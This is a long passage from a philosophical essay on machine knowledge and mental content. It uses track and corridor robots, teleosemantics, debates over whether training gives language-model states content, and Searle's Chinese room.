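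A machine knows p at a point (r, m), written K p, if and only if p is true at every point (r′, m′) in the system where the machine is in the same state, so that s(r′, m′) = s(r, m).

The framework does not specify what goes into a local state. *Anonymity and Information Hiding in Multiagent Systems* notes that a local state need not record the machine's earlier local states, so a machine can forget. The rule of thumb in *Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action* is to include the local information that the machine may use when choosing its actions. By that rule, a log file that a robot writes but never reads would not be part of its local state.

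### A robot on a track

Suppose a robot stands at some whole-number position on a long straight track. Its sensor gives a whole number that differs from the true position by at most 1. The robot has no memory, so its local state is just the current reading. Its goal is to be at position 4, 5 or 6.

When the reading is 5, the robot must be at 4, 5 or 6. All three are in the goal, so the robot knows it is in the goal. When the reading is 4, the robot could be at 3, which is outside the goal, so it doesn't know whether it is in the goal.

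Now suppose we allow only histories in which the robot starts at position 4 and moves forward. It can then never be at 3, so a reading of 4 leaves only positions 4 and 5, and the robot knows it is in the goal.

| Reading | Possible positions, all histories | In the goal? | Possible positions, starting at 4 and moving forward | In the goal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2, 3, 4 | does not know | 4 | knows |
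| 4 | 3, 4, 5 | does not know | 4, 5 | knows |
| 5 | 4, 5, 6 | knows | 4, 5, 6 | knows |
| 6 | 5, 6, 7 | does not know | 5, 6, 7 | does not know |

At reading 4, the robot has the same sensor and circuits in both halves of the table, and it may even be standing at the same position. The only difference is which other histories we count as possible. *A note on knowledge-based programs and specifications* makes the general point that what a process knows at one point depends on which other points are possible, so we can't work it out from a single run.

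This does not show that knowledge is merely a product of the modeller's choices. If someone always places the robot at 4, and it has no reverse gear, then the smaller set of histories describes its circumstances better. Two identical robots in different circumstances could then know different things, as is often said of people. But it is hard to decide which histories to count as possible. If we admit only the history that actually happens, and the reading 4 occurs just once in it, then at that moment the robot knows every truth, including what the weather is on Mars. If we admit every history that physics allows, some will contain a short circuit that produces a reading of 5 at position 40, so the robot hardly ever knows where it is.

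Any useful system lies somewhere between these extremes, and the formula doesn't tell us where. (The corridor robot's bit F guarantees all four of its candidate contents if we admit only locked doors, and nothing but the low reading once we admit electrical faults.)

### Robots that stop when they know

The track robot is a variant of one from research on motion planning. In *Knowledge as a tool in motion planning and uncertainty*, Ronen Brafman, Jean-Claude Latombe, Yoram Moses and Yoav Shoham asked when a robot with unreliable movement and sensing has a *sound and complete termination condition*, a rule that never stops the robot outside the goal and never lets it miss the goal altogether.

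*Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems* (Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2013) describes such a robot. It starts at position 0, and the environment may push it forward one position at each step. The robot can only halt. Its sensor errs by at most 1, and its goal is to halt at positions 2 to 4. The solution is to halt as soon as the reading is 3 or more.

A reading of 3 guarantees that the robot is between 2 and 4. A reading of 4 does too, even though the sensor could also produce it at position 5, because the robot can't get to position 5. The lowest reading at position 4 is 3, so the robot will have halted there at the latest. The guarantee from a reading of 4 therefore depends partly on the robot's own halting rule.

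If the rule instead makes the robot halt only when the reading is exactly 3, the robot might get readings of 2, 4 and 4 at positions 2, 3 and 4, and carry on to position 5. A reading of 4 then no longer guarantees that the robot is in the goal, so at that reading it doesn't know that it should halt. Both robots obey the instruction "halt when, and only when, you know you are in the goal", but only the first can rely on halting there. Brafman and his colleagues found that instructions of this sort can have several implementations. Huang and van der Meyden (2016), in *The complexity of approximations for epistemic synthesis (extended abstract)*, explain that this is because knowledge determines actions and actions in turn affect knowledge.

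*Using Counterfactuals in Knowledge-Based Programming* describes how to build a system from a program and a *context*, which covers the surroundings and any restriction on which runs are admissible. The system contains every admissible run that the program could have generated in that context. The program is a fact about the machine, so the modeller doesn't choose it. This only partly answers the worry about the modeller, because the modeller still chooses the context, as when the robot was started at position 4.

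Engineers accept this dependence because the definition is useful to them. Huang and van der Meyden describe two robots that must meet without colliding as they approach from opposite ends of a track. One of them, which starts at 0, must halt when it knows that its position is at least 2. With a perfect sensor it halts at 2. With a sensor that errs by up to 1, it can halt at any reading from 3 to 5, and it ends up somewhere between 2 and 4. If its first readings are 0, 1 and 3 at positions 0, 1 and 2, it halts at 2. If it reads 2 at both position 2 and position 3, then 3 at position 4, it halts at 4. It cannot halt too early in either case, because it halts only when it knows it has reached 2, and whatever it knows is true. This proof does not depend on how the sensor works.

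Knowledge of this sort is all or nothing. A robot does not know something if the system includes any possibility, however unlikely, that it is false. *Towards Bridging the Gap between High-Level Reasoning and Execution on Robots* (2024) describes a robot that approaches a wall until it knows it is close enough. Its sonar gives the correct distance with a likelihood of 0.8, and is out by one unit in either direction with a likelihood of 0.1 each. In the example, the robot moves again after a reading of 2 because it could still be three units away, though this is not very likely. It knows that it is at most two units away only after a reading of 1.

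### Knowing too much and never being wrong

The definition implies what philosophers call *logical omniscience*. Suppose a machine knows that p, and q follows logically from p. Then p is true at every point where the machine has its present local state, so q is true at those points too. The machine therefore knows that q, however long the proof is. It also knows every truth of mathematics, since these are true at every point.

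A carefully designed program for checking passwords stores only a scrambled version of the password, from which nobody can recover the original in any reasonable time. The program scrambles whatever a user types and compares the result with the stored version. If only one permitted password produces that version, then the password is the same in every situation in which the program holds that version, so by the definition the program knows the password. The designers would disagree, because the scheme was meant to keep the program from knowing it.

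Defenders can reply that this is *implicit* knowledge, the most that any program could extract from the state with unlimited time to compute. Implicit knowledge is sensible to measure. Huang and van der Meyden, for example, value programs that make the best use of the knowledge implicit in an agent's local state, and Newell took a similar view of knowledge about a chess position. But people who ask whether a program knows a password usually want to know whether it could tell someone, which the formula does not show.

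Under this definition, a machine also knows every fact that the modeller holds fixed. If Paris is the capital of France in every run, the track robot and Block's conversation machine both know that it is.

The definition rules out false knowledge, because whatever a machine's state guarantees is true in every situation where the machine is in that state, including the actual one. But it therefore cannot account for misrepresentation. If the track robot's sensor reads 5 when the robot is at position 2, the error is larger than the model allows, so the actual history is not in the system and the formula does not apply to it. If we add that history to the system, a reading of 5 no longer guarantees that the robot is in the goal, so the robot knows less than we thought but is not mistaken.

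Logicians who want to allow for false beliefs usually rank situations by plausibility. The machine believes that p if p is true in the most plausible of the situations compatible with its local state. Suppose we include histories in which the sensor errs by 3, but rank them as less plausible than the rest. When the sensor reads 5, the robot believes it is in the goal, and if it is really at position 2, its belief is false.

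That is the right result, but something has to determine the ranking. We might rank situations by how often they occur, but faults could be common in a damp warehouse and rare in the factory where the engineers tested the robot. The robot's own behaviour might be a better basis. If it remembers its readings, and gets a 5 and then a 1 while standing still, it can't accept both. The reading it disregards gives us some evidence about which faults it treats as less plausible. The memoryless robot gives us no such evidence, so any ranking we assign to it seems to be ours and not the robot's.

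The modeller also chooses the basic propositions and specifies the situations in which each is true. We call positions 4 to 6 the goal, so at reading 5 the robot knows it is in the goal. By the same definition, it knows that its position is less than 7 and that the square of its position is no more than 36. The modeller's choice here is a less serious problem than the fault McDermott complained about, because changing a name makes no difference as long as the sentence is true in the same situations. But the definition doesn't determine which of these facts the robot's state is about.

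One could select the strongest proposition that the state guarantees, from which all the others follow. When the reading is 5, this proposition says that the reading is 5, that the position is 4, 5 or 6, and that everything the modeller has held fixed is true. This answer is definite, but it is not what people mean when they say that the robot thinks it has arrived. McCarthy's criterion of economy at least favoured fewer beliefs. Without some such restriction, we also have to say that a tree knows its age, since the number of its rings guarantees it. The rule of thumb about local states may exclude the tree, because a tree does not use its rings to choose actions, but this adds a condition about use that is not part of the notion of a guarantee.

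### What a robot would need in order to wonder

At reading 4, with all histories allowed, the track robot does not know whether it is in the goal. This does not imply that the robot wonders whether it is, since a stone also lacks that information and does not wonder about anything.

Standard logics of knowledge cannot express the difference, because they describe only what agents know and don't know. In *Inquisitive epistemic logic*, Ciardelli and Roelofsen (2014) set out to add the issues that agents entertain. Ciardelli argues that a model should describe both information and issues, because people who exchange information are trying to achieve goals by raising and addressing issues.

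In this logic, a body of information is the set of situations it leaves open. A question corresponds to all the bodies of information that would settle it. Each agent has a body of information and a set of issues, represented by the bodies of information that would settle everything the agent wants settled. An agent *entertains* a question if any information that would settle its issues would also settle the question. It *wonders* about a question if it entertains the question and its present information does not settle it.

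Suppose the track robot is at reading 4, which leaves positions 3, 4 and 5 open, and its only issue is whether it is in the goal. Information that left only position 3 open would settle this, and so would information that left 4 and 5 open. The robot therefore wonders whether it is in the goal. It does not wonder exactly where it is, because its issue could be settled with both 4 and 5 still open. At reading 5 it knows that it is in the goal and stops wondering. A second robot at reading 4 with no issues wonders about nothing.

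The two robots have the same information, and in the logic they differ only because the modeller has assigned them different issues. For a real robot, we want to know what makes one assignment correct. A natural suggestion is to look at what the robot does about its ignorance. If a robot with a memory stands still and gets a reading of 4 and then 5, only positions 4 and 5 remain. A robot that wonders whether it is in the goal now has its answer and should stop, but one that wonders where it is should continue until it gets a 3, which would put it at 4, or a 6, which would put it at 5. So when a robot stops taking readings is evidence about which question it is trying to answer.

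The sonar robot does not quite pass this test. Its program takes a reading after every move, whether or not anything is in doubt. When a reading leaves open that the robot is too far from the wall, it moves closer to make sure it is close enough, instead of finding out whether it already was. To wonder, a robot would need a state that appears when a question is open, makes the robot seek relevant information, and goes away when the question is settled.

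Even this might not fix which question the robot has. Suppose it halts when it finds that it is in the goal. Its search then fits "Am I in the goal?" and "Should I halt?" equally well, so its behaviour gives no more reason to say that it is wondering what to do than that it is wondering whether it is in the goal.

Philosophers disagree about whether wondering requires a search. Friedman (2026), in *The Examined Life*, uses *curiosity*, and sometimes *wondering*, for the state someone is in when a question arises for them. She includes cases in which the person wants the answer only for some other purpose, so a robot that needs its position only to halt could qualify. On this definition, someone could be curious without ever looking for an answer, for example if an implant answered each question as soon as it arose for them. If the definition is right, taking more readings is a sign of wondering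 rather than what wondering consists in, and we would still have to explain what it is for a question to arise for a robot.

Peter Carruthers also thinks that these attitudes have questions as their contents, but he starts from animals and infants. He argues that questioning attitudes are basic, don't require language, and cause creatures to explore and search. Monkeys look for information when they are ignorant, and some researchers infer that they are aware of their own ignorance. Carruthers thinks a question about the world explains the behaviour better. He also denies that curiosity is a desire for knowledge, since an animal with no concept of knowledge couldn't have that desire.

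Carruthers's account is the more encouraging one for roboticists, because it specifies a causal role that engineers could try to build. The robot would need only a state directed at the question of where it is, with the right effects on its search, and would not need to represent that it doesn't know its position. It is harder to say whether a loop that takes readings until a condition is met has such a state. His examples are creatures that can search in many ways, while the track robot can search in only one.

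Friedman and the logicians also differ on how wondering excludes knowledge. In the logic, it is impossible to wonder about a question whose answer you know. Friedman has instead proposed a norm that you *ought not* to wonder about such a question. Archer, in *Wondering about What You Know*, rejects even the norm, and argues that wondering has other functions besides taking us from ignorance to knowledge. The logical version looks too strong when combined with logical omniscience. Every agent would know whether a given large number is prime, because the answer is the same in every possible situation, so no agent could wonder about it, although mathematicians do.

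*Wondering on and with Purpose* (2022) proposes that wondering is an activity and does not require a desire to know the answer. Someone who wonders about a question considers its possible answers, treating each as only possible, and the mechanisms that guide this process have the function of improving her knowledge or understanding. *Wondering and Epistemic Desires* argues instead that anyone who wonders about a question wants at least to improve their position on it in some way.

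On the activity view, a robot that lists positions 3, 4 and 5 and crosses them off as readings come in is closer to wondering than one that only repeats a measurement until a number changes. But the function of the crossing-off mechanism also matters, and we can't determine it from what the robot's state guarantees, because a mechanism can have the function of improving a robot's information even when it fails to do so.

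## The view that causes and functions fix what a state is about

If a state represents whatever it guarantees, it can never be wrong. The simplest causal theory, on which a state represents whatever causes it, has the same defect. Suppose steam from a kitchen reflects enough light from the corridor robot's range sensor to set F to 1. Walls also set F to 1, so on this theory F means "wall or steam". That content is true when the robot turns back from a cloud of steam, so the robot has made no mistake. If an electrical fault can also set F to 1, the content becomes "wall or steam or fault", and F is still never wrong. Philosophers call this the *disjunction problem*, because logicians call a sentence built with "or" a disjunction.

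To explain how a robot can be wrong when steam sets off one of its states, a theory has to separate the causes that give the state its content from those that merely set it off.

### Sorting the causes

In his 1981 book *Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, Fred Dretske proposed a solution in which a state's content is the information it comes to carry during a *learning period*. For example, a teacher corrects a child who is learning to recognise dogs until she applies the idea only to dogs. If a fox at dusk sets off the same state after the learning period, the child is wrong.

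The corridor robot came with a threshold of 0.5 m, so it never learned anything. Suppose instead that its threshold is adjustable, and that an engineer corrects the robot for a week in a test corridor that is either empty or closed off by a door. By the end of the week, F goes to 1 only for doors. If steam sets F to 1 a month later, F is wrong.

Jerry Fodor objected that such a theory ignores what would have happened during training under other conditions. If steam had drifted in that week, it would also have set F to 1. For Dretske, a state carries the information that something is true only if the state guarantees it, so even in training F carried only the information that there was a door or steam.

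The learning period does not remove any of F's four rival contents either. In the test corridor, low readings, nearby objects, blocked corridors and failed journeys always occurred together. If the engineer tried to separate them by releasing balloons and correcting the robot each time it turned back, the robot would never finish its training, because a balloon and a door at the same distance produce the same reading.

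Fodor's own solution, *asymmetric dependence*, does not rely on a learning period. On a dark night a cow may prompt someone to say "horse", but only because horses prompt the word. If horses stopped prompting it, cows would stop too. If cows stopped prompting it because we got better at recognising them, horses would still prompt it. The word therefore means *horse* rather than *horse or cow*.

This works well for steam. If engineers switched the sensor to a wavelength that passes through steam, steam would no longer set F, but walls still would. If they changed the program so that walls no longer set F, steam would no longer set it either. Steam setting F therefore depends on walls setting it, but not the reverse, so F does not mean "wall or steam".

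The same test gives F a less welcome content, "the reading is below the threshold", when we compare walls with sensor readings. If someone paints the walls so black that they return no light, walls stop setting F, but a low reading would still set it. If the program ignores low readings, neither low readings nor walls set F. So walls set F only because low readings do, and not the other way round. Fodor's answer to this sort of case was that people can recognise a horse from indefinitely many patterns of light and sound, so their recognition doesn't depend on any one pattern. That may be right about people, but everything that sets F does so through a single number, the sensor reading.

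### What a state is for

A heart pumps blood and makes a noise. According to the usual historical account, pumping is its function and the noise is not, because pumping by earlier hearts helps explain why animals still have hearts. *Teleosemantics* extends this account to mental content. On this view, a state represents the condition under which it is supposed to occur, and what it is supposed to do depends on how similar states helped in the past.

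The philosopher Karl Bergman (2021), in *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?*, gives a basic version with two requirements. For a state to mean that p, its predecessors must have contributed to success by occurring when p was true, and the system's other states must have different conditions of their own. The second requirement excludes background conditions from what a state means. The robot needs a charged battery to avoid obstacles, but it needs one just as much when F is 0, so F does not mean that the battery is charged.

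Robot designs can survive for a similar reason, even though robots do not breed. Suppose the manufacturer tried several designs and kept this one because its robots wasted fewer journeys. Turning back because of steam or an electrical fault never saved a journey. F is therefore wrong in both cases, which removes the disjunction problem. F could keep its content even if it were wrong most of the time, say in a steamy laundry, because a thing can have a function it seldom performs.

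This leaves the question of which condition F is supposed to go with. The standard example is the frog *Rana pipiens*. When a small dark thing moves across the frog's visual field, an internal state, R, makes it shoot out its tongue. In the wild, such things are often flies. The frog will also snap at an air gun pellet, but pellets never fed its ancestors, so R does not represent pellets. R could still represent several other things. Karen Neander noticed that these form a series, because the frog tracks small dark things *in order to* track flies, and tracks flies in order to track food. The four contents of F form the same kind of series.

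| | The frog's state R | The robot's bit F |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | A certain pattern of light on the retina | The reading is below the threshold |
| Low | A small dark moving thing is there | Something is within half a metre |
| High | A fly is there | The corridor is blocked |
| Highest | Food is there | Going on will fail |

Past success depended on every row, so the basic theory gives no reason to prefer one. Part of the difficulty is the *distance problem*, the question of how far along a chain of causes F's content lies. A wall reflects a pulse of light, the pulse produces a voltage in the sensor, and the program turns the voltage into a reading. F depends on each of these. Even if we decide that F is about the thing in front of the sensor, that thing is both an object within half a metre and an obstacle, just as a fly is both a small dark thing and a meal. We would still have to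 choose between a coarse description and a finer one.

Each end of the series has an advantage. Suppose F goes to 1 a hundred times in a month, and something is near on 98 of those occasions and the corridor is blocked on 90. F is true all 100 times if it is about the reading, 98 times if it is about something being near, and only 90 times if it is about the corridor being blocked, but those 90 are the times when turning back helps the robot. Bergman credits Manolo Martínez with the general point that low contents make a state more likely to be true, while high contents make its truth worth more.

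### Choosing between high and low contents

Ruth Millikan favours high contents. She starts from the system that uses a state, which she calls its *consumer*. The frog's tongue mechanism succeeds only when a snap brings in food, whichever visual cue produced R. The consumer of F is the routine that turns the robot round, which is useful only when the journey ahead is not worth continuing. Her approach rules out the low reading and the nearby object, and probably favours "going on will fail" over "the corridor is blocked".

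It is hard to limit F's content to that, however, because turning back helps only if another route is open, the battery lasts and the person expecting the parcel has not gone home. Should F mean all of that? Neander made the same objection using a male hoverfly that chases females. A chase produces offspring only if the female is fertile and lives long enough to lay eggs, so on Millikan's theory, a male seems to be making a mistake about a female if he chases her when a bat is about to eat her.

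Millikan replied that the content must also be something the producer of the state can detect. Martínez doubts that this helps, since producers can generally detect such specific conditions too, in the relevant sense. David Papineau suggested counting only what the consumer does without help from other systems. For the frog, that is catching flying insects. Bergman asks why it is not catching *non-poisonous* flying insects, given that the frog has no other system for avoiding poison.

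Paul Pietroski challenges high contents more directly with an imaginary case. His creatures, the kimu, have a brain state that makes them climb a hill to look at red sunsets. The trait has spread because they happen to be safe from predators on the hill. On Millikan's theory, the brain state represents the absence of predators, although only the colour red triggers it and a kimu may be unable to recognise a predator.

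Neander prefers low contents. A frog that snaps at a pellet is working as it should, so she finds it odd to say that it has made an error. People often make mistakes without malfunctioning, but she attributes this to learning and inference, which the frog's fixed reflex does not involve. By the same reasoning, a corridor robot that turns back from a balloon has made no mistake. F would mean that something is within half a metre, and her theory rules out "the corridor is blocked" and "going on will fail".

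Neander's difficulty is with the contents at the bottom of the table. If the robot is working properly when it turns back from a balloon, perhaps it is also working properly when it responds to a misleading pulse of light. F would then be about the pulse, the voltage, or the reading. Hardly anyone thinks frogs represent the excitation of their own retinas. Neander has tried to rule out such contents, but Bergman cites several critics who think she has failed.

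Nicholas Shea's theory, in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), falls between the two. We start with a task that a system performs robustly because evolution, learning or a similar process has stabilised its performance. We then ask which of a state's correlations explain the system's success without relying on a further correlation. F correlates with low readings, but this explains the saved journeys only because low readings correlate with obstacles, so the test rules out "the reading is below the threshold". It seems to rule out "something is within half a metre" too, since a nearby thing matters only if it blocks the corridor. Shea's test gives no obvious way to choose between the two contents that remain.

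### Accepting more than one content

Bergman thinks we should stop trying to choose a single content. He notes that Dretske, Papineau and Shea had all suggested that the contents of some simple states might be indeterminate, and he argues for this view. His argument develops one of Papineau's and begins with the disagreement about the frog. Millikan and Neander disagree both about how to get a single content out of the theory and about which content the right theory should deliver.

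Appeals to the purpose of talking about content do not settle this, because high contents are better for making sense of what an animal does, while low contents are better for reflecting what it can tell apart. Bergman concludes that the best explanation of the stalemate is that there is no single right answer.

Disagreement among experts is usually weak evidence for such a conclusion, because the answer may just be hard to find. But here the two sides could agree about the frog's eye, diet and ancestry and still disagree about what to call the content. It is hard to think of another fact about the frog that either side is missing.

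He also argues that the indeterminacy would be harmless. Nobody proposes that R represents distant helicopters, so the theory rules out most candidates. Suppose a sentence were indeterminate between "there is a fly over there" and "there is a small dark moving thing over there". A frog that understood it could still act on it and catch the fly.

In 2021 Bergman supported this with a comparison to vague words such as "bald", which people use without difficulty. Bergman (2024), in *Living with semantic indeterminacy*, concludes that vagueness is most likely a different phenomenon from indeterminacy. The later paper relies instead on a definition, under which a theory is indeterminate if some state meets its conditions for two or more contents. Nothing in that definition is incoherent, and Bergman proposes to judge such a theory like any other, by whether it makes sense of the contents people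 ascribe and their reasons for ascribing them.

On his view, the frog's state really has several contents, each tied to a different norm. F would likewise have most or all of its four possible contents. This is close to Lewis's more daring policy for ties, which was to credit Karl with all of them. The drawback is that when the balloon drifts past, we have to specify which content we mean before we can say whether the robot has made a mistake.

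The more serious worry is that the indeterminacy will also apply to belief. Most philosophers are confident that a person can believe there is a fly in the room, rather than just that there is a small dark thing, and they would reject a theory of content that implied otherwise. Bergman replies that beliefs have more definite contents than the frog's state because they are used in inference.

Bergman first considers how a state arises. If many different combinations of signals can produce it, there is no single sensory trigger for it to be about. It could still be about a long disjunction of triggers, but Dretske argued in 1986 that this can't be right, because learning keeps changing the list. Bergman imagines a frog that learns to ignore small dark things when it has just heard the pop of an air gun. If the frog's internal state R had meant "small dark thing" all along, the frog would now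 be failing to register something true, and we would have to say that it had learned badly, even though it has become better at feeding itself. It makes more sense to say that R was always about flies or food.

A state that contributes to many kinds of behaviour has no single action whose success could give it a very specific high content either. Its content can only be the condition common to all its uses. Bergman suggests that, for the belief that p, this condition is that p is so.

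We can try this on an improved corridor robot. Suppose engineers add a camera and a bumper, and the robot learns which signals to trust. F then has no single trigger, so we can rule out the low reading as its content. Suppose also that when F is 1, the robot now marks the corridor as closed on a map for other robots and calls a caretaker to clear it. Neither action helps if the only trouble is a failing motor, which rules out "going on will fail". Neither helps if the only thing nearby is a balloon, which rules out "something is within half a metre". The remaining candidate is "the corridor is blocked".

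If this is right, the content of F depends on how much else the robot can do with it, and the same bit can have indeterminate content in a simple machine and definite content in a richer one. Bergman admits that his argument is impressionistic. In particular, Peter Schulte pointed out to him that the content of the learning frog's state might change as the state's triggers change, in which case R could have been about small dark things to begin with.

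### Whether training can supply a function

Engineers chose F, but nobody chooses the internal states of a large neural network one by one. Training repeatedly adjusts the network's numerical weights and keeps the changes that improve its score. Many teleosemanticists count learning as a kind of selection, so these states could have functions too. What they represent would then depend on the effect training selected them for.

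In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue that some of a language model's states are about the world, independently of how readers interpret them, even though the model learns from text alone. Their argument, which they revised substantially in 2025, requires a state to carry information about something in the world and to have the function of carrying it. They think the first requirement is easy to meet, since people who live in the world wrote the text. To meet the second, they distinguish a model's *proximate* function, which is to predict the next word, from the *ultimate* functions it serves by doing so, such as describing things accurately.

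Their main evidence for ultimate functions is the training that follows word prediction. Developers collect pairs of answers, ask people which is better, and adjust the model to give the preferred kind more often. If the judges consider only which answer is more truthful, the adjustment strengthens whichever internal states help produce true answers. Those states help because they carry information about the facts, so on this account they are selected for accuracy about the world, and that becomes their function. A model that sometimes invents things can still have states with this function, because its inventions are failures to perform it.

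Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more tentatively that word prediction could be enough in some domains. People can describe one situation in many ways, so a network can predict text more efficiently by tracking the situation than by memorising the sentences. Their best example is a small network that learned from transcripts of the board game Othello and came to encode the position on the board. They do not expect this in every domain, since games have fixed rules and most conversation does not. The published version, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), argues that language models can meet both requirements without images or a body. In a 2026 blog post about the paper, they stress that this is a claim about content, and that a system can have states with content but no mind.

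*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, applies the same sort of theory and gets a different answer. It concludes that word prediction selects for states that represent which words occur together, and that later training redirects these states towards what people believe, as expressed in their writing and their ratings of the model's answers. This conclusion doesn't rule out that LLMs understand things about the world, because the paper also argues that a system can do so without having states that are directed at the world.

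Florin Cojocariu (2023), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, thinks that the selected effect is *linguistic adequacy*, meaning text that suits its context and satisfies the people who judge it. (The paper appeared in 2026, in a journal issue dated 2023, and answers the 2025 revision.) He accepts that training is a real process of selection and that raters care about the facts. But a rater compares text with her own beliefs, and the model receives only a score. The frog, by contrast, goes hungry when its own state is wrong. He argues that the language model's connection with the world comes from its raters.

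The three accounts largely agree about what happens in training, but a false belief shows how they differ. Suppose most of the judges think that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. A model that agrees with them gets a better score than one that tells the truth, and training strengthens whatever states produced the agreement. Coelho Mollo and Millière can say that the judges are usually right, and that the states survive because they usually track the facts. But the facts improved the score only because the judges believed them, and the same beliefs would have improved it even if they had been false. The frog's case is different, because a pellet never feeds a frog, however much it looks like a fly. So for this kind of training, the case for human beliefs as the selected effect looks stronger than the case for facts.

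This is the distance problem again, with a person in the middle of the chain. A fact leads to a person's belief, the belief leads to a rating, and the rating changes the model. Someone who accepts Bergman's view could say that the model's resulting state has several contents, one for each link. That would leave open whether the model represents that Paris is the capital of France or that people think so, and these two contents differ more than "fly" and "small dark thing" do.

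The problem is less severe when training rewards a result that does not depend on what any judge believes, such as a program passing its tests or a robot arm lifting a cup. Coelho Mollo and Millière point to recent robots, including Google's Gemini Robotics, whose developers train them on images, language, bodily states and movements together. They think some of these robots' internal states survive training because they help the robot change its surroundings in the right way. If a language model only sends commands to a separate robotic body, that body does not help fix what the model's states are about, because it played no part in selecting them.

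Cojocariu's other main argument is that a language model has no live connection with what it talks about. He imagines settlers on Mars who bring along a model trained on Earth. Their use of "outside" soon changes, because outside is now a lethal vacuum, but the model keeps recommending a step outside for some fresh air. The example shows that the model's states will not change with the world until someone trains it on new text. It shows less clearly that those states are not about the world. A frog in a pond where every small dark thing is a pellet would also keep snapping, and on a historical theory its state would still be about flies, or food, and would be wrong.

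If training does create functions, they may not match our concepts. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that the contents of a model's states may be partly or wholly alien, because the pressures that shaped them were so unlike those that shaped us. A state could then have a definite content that none of our sentences express, and an interpreter who found that several sentences fit the state equally well might wrongly conclude that its content was indeterminate.

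### A duplicate with no history

Historical theories have an odd consequence for things that have the right structure but the wrong past. In 1987 Donald Davidson described Swampman, an imaginary creature that comes into existence by chance and is exactly like Davidson down to the last atom. Swampman would walk and talk just as Davidson did. But Hundertmark (2023), in *The Dilemma of Ahistorical Teleosemantics*, explains that standard teleosemantics has to deny that any of its states represent anything, because none of them has a history of selection. Similarly, if lightning struck a scrapyard and happened to assemble a perfect corridor robot, its F would have no content at all. (This is compatible with Lewis's assumptions, since the physical facts he starts from include Karl's history.)

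The problem is more realistic for software. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, objects to the 2023 version of Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument, which he reads as granting reference to the world only to models that have had human feedback. If a model is already so good that the feedback changes nothing, the models before and after feedback are identical, but on that view only the second refers to anything. Søgaard adds that people constantly copy models, so whether a copy understands anything would depend on its copying history.

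Ordinary copying poses little difficulty, because a copy can inherit a function from the original, as a frog does from its parents. The unchanged model is a harder case. A defender could say that the feedback selected its states by retaining them when it might have altered them. This reply is consistent, but it makes content depend on an event that left no trace in the machine. The 2025 revision weakens the contrast slightly by allowing that word prediction alone may sometimes be enough.

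Critics also object that if a state's content depends on its history, we can seldom know what that content is, since nobody observed, for example, how frogs evolved. This objection is weaker for machines whose developers keep records of the training data and scoring rules.

Some philosophers have tried to define functions without appealing to history. Timothy Schroeder derives them from regulation. On his account, a state has the function of matching some condition if the system tends to correct the state when it does not match. The scrapyard robot updates F whenever its sensor reading changes but does nothing to correct F when there is steam ahead, so F would have the function of matching the reading, not the corridor. Bence Nanay proposes that a state that guides action has the function of carrying information about something if carrying it *would* improve the organism's fitness. If we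 replace fitness with completed deliveries, the scrapyard robot's F could be about obstacles after all.

Hundertmark argues that all such theories face a dilemma, because they depend on what a system is disposed to do. Suppose again that the wire between F and the motors breaks. If we consider the robot in its present state, no information in F would help it make a delivery, so F loses its content as soon as the wire breaks, which is implausible. If we instead consider what would help under standard conditions, with the wire intact, something has to make those conditions standard. Hundertmark thinks the most plausible candidates are design and past selection. An ordinary corridor robot was designed to have an intact wire. But nobody designed the robot from the scrapyard, and no earlier robot of its kind ever worked, so a broken wire is as standard for it as an intact one.

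## The view that only conscious minds have definite content of their own

Unlike the scrapyard robot, an ordinary corridor robot was designed by an engineer. If F is about blocked corridors because the engineer wanted a detector for them, F's content seems to belong to the engineer, and the robot only borrows it. Some philosophers think this is true of every machine. Others argue that only conscious experience can make a thought be about one thing rather than another, so a machine without experience could have no definite beliefs, whoever built it.

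The argument from borrowing concerns where content comes from, while the argument from consciousness concerns what makes it definite. People often confuse the two, partly because John Searle defended both. Fred Dretske agreed that a newly built machine has only borrowed content, but he thought it could acquire content of its own by learning. The scrapyard robot has no designer to borrow content from, but according to the argument from consciousness, it would still have no definite beliefs unless it was conscious.

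### Original content and the Chinese room

Philosophers call the property of being about something *intentionality*. Searle distinguished *original* intentionality, which a state has in its own right, from *derived* intentionality, or borrowed content. A thirsty woman's desire is about water whether or not anyone interprets it. The French sentence for "I am thirsty" is about thirst only because French speakers use it that way. Searle added that a lawn has neither kind, so a gardener who calls it thirsty is only talking as if it had intentionality. On this view, F has derived intentionality, like the French sentence, when the engineer uses it to stand for an obstacle. When an onlooker says that the robot thinks the corridor is blocked, the onlooker is talking about F as the gardener talks about the lawn.

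Someone who believes that computers could have minds may accept that simple programs have only derivative intentionality. SIUE's *Searle*, a set of university teaching notes, gives the example of a chess computer, which is probably too simple to have any other kind. The dispute is about functionalism, which implies that a computer running a sophisticated enough program would have original intentionality just because it runs that program.

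Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, used a thought experiment to argue that running a program cannot be enough for understanding. He imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and a rulebook in English. People outside pass in more Chinese symbols. He looks up their shapes in the rulebook and passes out the symbols it prescribes. The rules are so good that the people outside take his answers for those of a native speaker. He does everything that a computer does when it runs a program, but he doesn't understand a word of Chinese.

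In Scientific American (1990), Searle argued more generally that a program is a set of rules for manipulating symbols by their form, and that such rules are not enough to give the symbols content. The Chinese symbols have content for the people outside the room, and in his view the symbols inside a computer likewise have content only for people outside it.

A common reply is that the man is only part of the system, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that if the man memorised the rulebook and did all the work in his head, he would be the whole system and still wouldn't understand Chinese. This answer assumes that any understanding in the man's head would be available to him, which Searle's opponents deny.

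Another reply, more relevant to the corridor robot, is that the symbols could have causal connections with the world if some came from a camera and others drove a set of motors. Searle answered that the man would still be matching shapes, with no idea that a camera was involved, and that the reply already concedes that symbol manipulation is not enough. People who explain content by causes or functions can accept that concession, because they never claimed that a program fixes content by itself. The man's ignorance is also a weak objection to their theories, which imply that a frog's internal state can be about flies although no part of the frog's brain knows what the state is about.

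Searle held that the brain's causal powers produce intentionality, and he allowed that an artefact with equivalent powers could have it too. His Chinese room is therefore a better argument against functionalism about programs than against machine beliefs in general.

### Whether a language model's words mean anything

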